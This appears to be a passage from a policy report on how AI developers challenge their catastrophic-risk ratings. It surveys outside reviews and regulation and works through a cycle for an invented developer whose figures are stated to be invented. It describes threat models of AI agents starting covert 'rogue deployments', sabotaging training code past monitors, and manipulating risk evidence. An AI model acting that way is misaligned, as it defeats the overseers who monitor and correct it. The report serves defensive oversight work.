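Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a safety case, a written argument that the risk was acceptable, once a model reached certain dangerous abilities. An internal governance body had to find the argument adequate before general release. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta brought in outside experts to help imagine how its models could cause harm, while senior managers decided whether to release them. None of these three frameworks required outside review of the company's argument, and Anthropic's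 policy requires it only in narrow circumstances.

Developers can do more than their written rules require. METR used a similar checklist of assumptions with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release the model, unlike on the night before Challenger's launch. But such caution is the company's choice, and it could choose differently next time.

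The European Union and California both have rules on review, though neither requires what METR did for Anthropic. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

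Under the Code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about serious risks and give the people who assess those risks enough independence to be unbiased. These measures come closer to the conditions for effective challenge in banking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that honestly overlooks a danger, as Anthropic did with its contractors,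 may therefore not have broken the law.

Both sets of rules focus more on testing models than on challenging the argument in a risk report. An evaluator could satisfy its brief by testing a model's classifiers and finding that they block 99 percent of dangerous requests. It would have no reason to ask whether 50,000 people were using the model without them.

### Which of the four techniques developers use

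The reviews so far mostly resemble red-teaming of assumptions, because METR, the Stress-Testing Team and Claude all examined whether the evidence justified the conclusion. Published procedures include little or none of the other three techniques.

| Technique | Closest practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | Lists of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe | Starting from the assumption that it has happened and the assessment was wrong |
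| Reference-class forecasting | Anthropic's review of its past reports | A correction based on how often past ratings were too low |
| Devil's advocacy | The internal Stress-Testing Team | Someone assigned to argue for a higher rating |
| Red-teaming of assumptions | METR's reviews and Claude's review | A separate estimate of the risk |

Staff may well hold pre-mortems without publishing anything about them. The lists of threats in Anthropic's reports are a poor substitute because they start with what a model might do. A team that started by assuming the report had turned out to be wrong would have more reason to consider what the company might have overlooked, such as a group of users without safeguards.

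Anthropic's corrections could eventually form a reference class. Of the four ratings it had to revisit in August, it decided that one had been too low when published, and it raised another because of new uncertainty. If ratings were as likely to need lowering as raising, two changes would both be upward a quarter of the time, so this record is far too short to justify an uplift. The record would become more useful if other developers also published their corrections and all of them replaced labels such as "low" with numbers.

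Members of the Stress-Testing Team can say what they believe, and they endorsed the pilot's rating, so the team is not strictly a devil's advocate. Nemeth's experiments suggest this may be an advantage. The senior staff who disagreed about the misalignment rating were apparently genuine dissenters, and the public learned of their disagreement through Claude's review. Under its policy, Anthropic sends internal comments to the board and Trust but does not have to include a dissenting view in the published report.

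Even the red-teaming is incomplete, because METR said whether it agreed with Anthropic's ratings but did not publish its own probability of a catastrophe. Two organizations can both call a risk "very low" when one means one in 1,000 and the other means one in a million. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on a rating and still have a larger disagreement than any of the issues METR listed.

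## Building challenge into a developer's risk-report cycle

The cycle proposed in this section combines the four techniques. It is designed for Marlow, an invented AI developer that publishes a risk report every four months, and all of Marlow's figures are invented too. Some real developers have used parts of the cycle, but none has published a trial of the whole cycle.

The example follows one claim, that the risk from internal use is very low. Internal use means a company's use of its own models, often before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models tend to be more capable than public ones, often have access to training systems, and get little outside scrutiny. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage this risk. Delaney and colleagues suggest arguing from means,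 motive and opportunity: whether a model could do serious harm, whether it would try, and whether it could do so undetected.

As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they lack the means to cause harm, and the argument that they lack the motive is already weak. In early 2026 METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Marlow's claim therefore depends mainly on agents lacking the opportunity, and above all on staff noticing and stopping a serious attempt in time.

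### The steps and their cost

Marlow defines its ratings before anyone makes an estimate, because thresholds can shift. "Very low" means less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe over the next year, "low" means up to 1 in 1,000, and "moderate" means anything higher. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. There may be good reasons for such a change, but it makes earlier and later ratings hard to compare.

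An internal audit team runs the cycle. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes such a team as reporting to the board instead of senior managers and checking whether a company's risk management works.

| Step | Inputs | People | Hours | Output | Sign that it has become a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates (week 1) | The claim and the rating definitions | 8 assessors | 16 | 8 written estimates with reasons | All the figures are close to the last rating |
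| Reference classes (weeks 1–2) | Incident records and past ratings | 1 auditor | 30 | At least three base rates | The same classes every time, with no effect |
| Register of assumptions (weeks 3–8) | The draft in progress | 3 authors, 2 testers | 70 | Assumptions with owners, warning signs and expiry dates | Nobody has removed or tested one for a year |
| Pre-mortem (week 9) | The full draft, minus its list of threats | 8 staff from other teams | 40 | Specific reasons for failure, each checked | Every reason was already in the draft |
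| Red team (weeks 9–11) | The full draft and all the evidence | 2 employees, 2 outsiders | 240 | A written critique and a separate estimate | It comments on wording and gives no estimate |
| Replies and decision (weeks 12–13) | Unedited objections | Authors, approvers and board | 60 | Written replies and a recorded decision | Replies such as "noted" |
| Scoring (until the next report) | Dated predictions | 1 auditor | 24 | Scores and corrections to old ratings | Every prediction comes true |

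The total is 480 hours, or 12 weeks of work for one person. The red team accounts for half of it.

### One claim from first estimate to decision

Let d be the chance that staff would fail to stop a serious attempt in time. Marlow puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 if staff would stop the attempt, and at a much higher figure, h, if they would not:

yearly risk = (1 − d) × 1/100,000 + d × h

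| Stage | d | h | Yearly risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 34,000 | Very low |
| Reference classes | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 | Low |
| Test of an assumption | 15% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,300 | Low |
| Pre-mortem | 32% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,100 | Low |
| Red team's estimate | 32% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 930 | Moderate |
| Authors' estimate after two fixes | 16.7% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,700 | Low |
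| Red team's estimate after two fixes | 16.7% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,900 | Low |

**Private estimates.** The eight assessors' estimates of d range from 0.5 to 30 percent, with a median of 2 percent. These imply a yearly risk between 1 in 67,000 and 1 in 3,300. The engineer who maintains the monitors gives the highest estimate, then explains it to the authors. The assessors write their estimates before any discussion because people tend to stay close to the first number they hear (anchoring), so eight similar figures given after a meeting might reflect only one person's judgment.

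The form's wording and the choice of whom to question afterward can also affect the answers. In the Anthropic staff survey that METR criticized, the lowest option for the chance that the model would soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could mean anything from 0 to 50 percent. The question also appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 employees whose answers implied higher risk, which could have pushed answers toward lower risk. Marlow's form has a neutral title and accepts any percentage, and the auditors question all eight assessors afterward.

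**Reference classes.** The auditor finds three records of how often monitoring fails. Marlow's monitors missed 4 of the 40 agent faults in its log, or 10 percent, but the log omits faults that nobody found. In an old security drill, staff missed 3 of 12 intrusions, or 25 percent. The third is Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, none of which staff noticed at the time. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a follow-up letter that the earliest went undetected for about three months. Marlow chooses 10 percent, the most flattering figure. The auditor records this choice, and everyone agrees to test the monitors.

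**Register of assumptions.** The authors list 22 assumptions, each with an expiry date, and nine of them depend on the monitors. Expiry dates matter most for claims that a model lacks some skill. Axios reports that Anthropic became less confident in its assessment of its strongest internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. To test the monitors, Marlow's staff plant 60 disguised examples of misbehavior, and the monitors miss nine, or 15 percent. The test could also have lowered the risk estimate. If the monitors had caught all 60, the rule of three would have capped d at 5 percent and the yearly risk at about 1 in 17,000, which is "very low".

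Participants in the pre-mortem know the claim and the safeguards but have not seen the risk report's list of threats. Mowshowitz argues that ruling out the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report is little evidence about other dangers, because the company had already thought about how to handle those eight. People who have not seen such a list are more likely to think of threats that are not on it.

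The leader announces that agents have sabotaged the training of Marlow's next model and nobody stopped them. One engineer writes that the alert came on a Saturday and nobody read it until Monday. The auditors check last year's 50 urgent alerts and find that 10 waited more than a day. If staff also respond too late to 20 percent of the attempts the monitors catch, d is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Marlow starts weekend cover without waiting for the decision.

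The red team makes its own list of problems before it sees the pre-mortem results. It accepts the 32 percent but thinks h is too low, because agents can change the next model's training code without a person's approval. An attempt that staff miss could therefore affect later models. The red team puts h at 1 in 300, which makes the rating "moderate".

**Replies and decision.** The authors accept that agents have too much access but think 1 in 300 is too high. For every objection they accept, Marlow requires them to change a number, a range or a safeguard, or explain why no change is necessary. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's August report conceded versions of his objections several times without changing its conclusions.

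The board and the people who approve the report receive all the objections and replies unedited. They allow continued use of the strongest model only if a person approves every change to the training code. Marlow adopts this requirement, and in drills staff answer 49 of 50 urgent alerts within a day. This lowers d to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 16.7 percent.

Marlow publishes a rating of "low", with both the authors' and the red team's estimates and a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,700. The range reflects the disagreement about h and the small size of the monitoring test, since nine misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 7 to 27 percent. It does not account for real misbehavior that is harder to spot than the planted examples, and Marlow says so next to the figures. The range is narrower than in the first private estimates, but calling Marlow more certain without this warning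 would be misleading.

The critique comes before the decision because, if Marlow had already announced the rating, the authors would have had more reason to dispute the weekend alerts than to investigate them.

### Scoring predictions and measuring the challenge

Nobody can score the 1 in 5,700 estimate, so the report also includes predictions that people can check by a set date. The auditor scores them four months later.

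| Prediction | Stated chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors will catch at least 55 of 60 new planted examples | 70% | No, they caught 52 |
| Staff will answer 95 percent of urgent alerts within a day | 80% | Yes |
| The monitors will be first to detect every serious agent fault | 60% | No, a researcher noticed one |

The average Brier score is (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.36) ÷ 3, or about 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent. Three predictions are weak evidence, but ten in every report would give 30 a year. The auditor also revisits the previous report, which rated the risk as "very low". The gap in weekend cover existed then too, so Marlow publishes a correction.

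To judge the challenge itself, Marlow can estimate how many problems everyone missed. Suppose the pre-mortem finds 12 genuine problems and the red team finds 15, including six of the same ones. The red team found half of the pre-mortem's problems, so it may have found about half of all the problems there are. That suggests a total of:

12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30

The two groups found 21 problems between them, which leaves about nine unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both groups tend to find the easy problems, more than nine remain, and if the red team reads the pre-mortem's list first, the calculation is invalid.

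Marlow also records how often challenge changes an estimate or a safeguard, and in which direction. If challenge only raises estimates, that suggests reviewers think raising them is their job. When a problem emerges after publication, the auditor checks whether anyone raised it during the cycle. If someone did, Marlow needs to handle objections better; otherwise, it needs different people or questions.

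### Constraints particular to AI developers

Nearly everyone at Marlow owns its shares, including the two employees on the red team. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if bad news lowers the price by 10 percent. Marlow can pay its auditors entirely in cash and let the board hire them, but the employees with the most technical knowledge will still be shareholders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that people who move from a technical team into audit need a cooling-off period before they review controls they helped design.

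Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognize bad practice. He also suggests making the team a contact point for whistleblowers. At Marlow, an engineer who is afraid to sign an objection could take it to an auditor, who could investigate and submit it in the engineer's place.

Qualified outside reviewers are scarce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports. METR took 52 days, from March 6 to April 27, to review one section of Anthropic's February report. If four developers each published three reports a year, reviewing one section of each at that pace would take 624 days, more than one team could finish in a year if it worked on one review at a time. Marlow therefore asks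 its two outsiders to examine only the claim on which the private estimates differed most.

A shared assessment could also save effort. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied four developers together, and Marlow's auditor could use the results as a reference class. But if every developer relies on the same few reviewers, they may all miss the same danger.

Some evidence is too sensitive to leave the company. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors examine the most sensitive material, while outside specialists check written answers about specific assumptions. The specialists then depend on the auditors' honesty. Marlow lets the specialists pick five answers at random and see the supporting evidence on site. If 20 percent of the answers were wrong, they would have a 67 percent chance of picking at least one of those.

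Marlow can redact secrets from the outsiders' review but can't block its publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but didn't, and METR wants future agreements to let developers only redact. The outsiders also state whether any redacted evidence was important to their conclusions, as METR did in its study of the four developers.

Completing a review quickly enough is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, and say even a limited review of an urgent issue takes six to eight weeks. But METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements after only 19 days. A developer could ask for such a list before making its decision and publish the full review later.

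Internal use can begin even sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review before Anthropic expanded internal use of agents based on that model. The most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored use. A four-month risk-report cycle is too slow to be the approval process for each new internal model.

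Marlow therefore uses its register of assumptions to decide when the rating needs an early update. If a new model might hide misbehavior better than the old one, staff repeat the planted test and recalculate the risk, which takes about 45 hours. They have 14 days, the deadline Delaney and colleagues propose when new evidence undermines a safety argument. Anthropic's policy allows 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Under either deadline, the new model could be in use before the update is finished, so Marlow doesn't let it change training code at all until then.

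Marlow uses AI reviewers only to find problems, which people then verify. It never treats a clean AI review as evidence of safety. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be capable of manipulating the evidence. To reduce the risk of shared blind spots, Marlow also uses a model from another developer, though the two models may have learned similar tendencies from similar data.

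### The case against the cycle

One objection is that this work takes effort away from direct testing. In 480 hours, Marlow could run about a dozen more tests like the one with planted misbehavior. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's current policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety efforts. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that assessment before deployment can't be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and handling incidents.

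Challenge can help a company choose what to test, since another dozen tests of the monitors would not have revealed that nobody read the alerts on Saturdays. But the objection is strong against the red team, because it takes 240 hours. A company with less time should keep the private estimates, the test of its most important assumption and the pre-mortem, and use a red team only when the estimates differ widely or the rating would change a decision.

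The cycle can also cause delay. If reviewers find a dangerous gap in week 9, a company might wait until week 13 to discuss it formally, which would be worse than having no procedure. Marlow avoids this by fixing urgent problems immediately, but it still needs several weeks to approve a rating, and a competitor that skips the process could release its model first. Marlow's managers will then be tempted to shorten the red team's work, so the board should decide in advance who may shorten it and require them to publish the reason.

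False reassurance may be the most serious danger, because a rating that has passed through seven steps looks more reliable than one person's guess, even if all seven steps relied on the same mistake. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, it had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but failed to fix known weaknesses, which attackers then used. Marlow could likewise have a complete register of assumptions but monitors that don't work.

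A developer could test whether the cycle is worth the time it takes. It could randomly assign half of the claims in its next few reports to the full cycle and the rest to ordinary review, and spend the time saved on direct testing. Auditors would count the real gaps that each approach found and how many of them the developer fixed. These counts could be available after a few reports, while it would take years to see which ratings needed correction.
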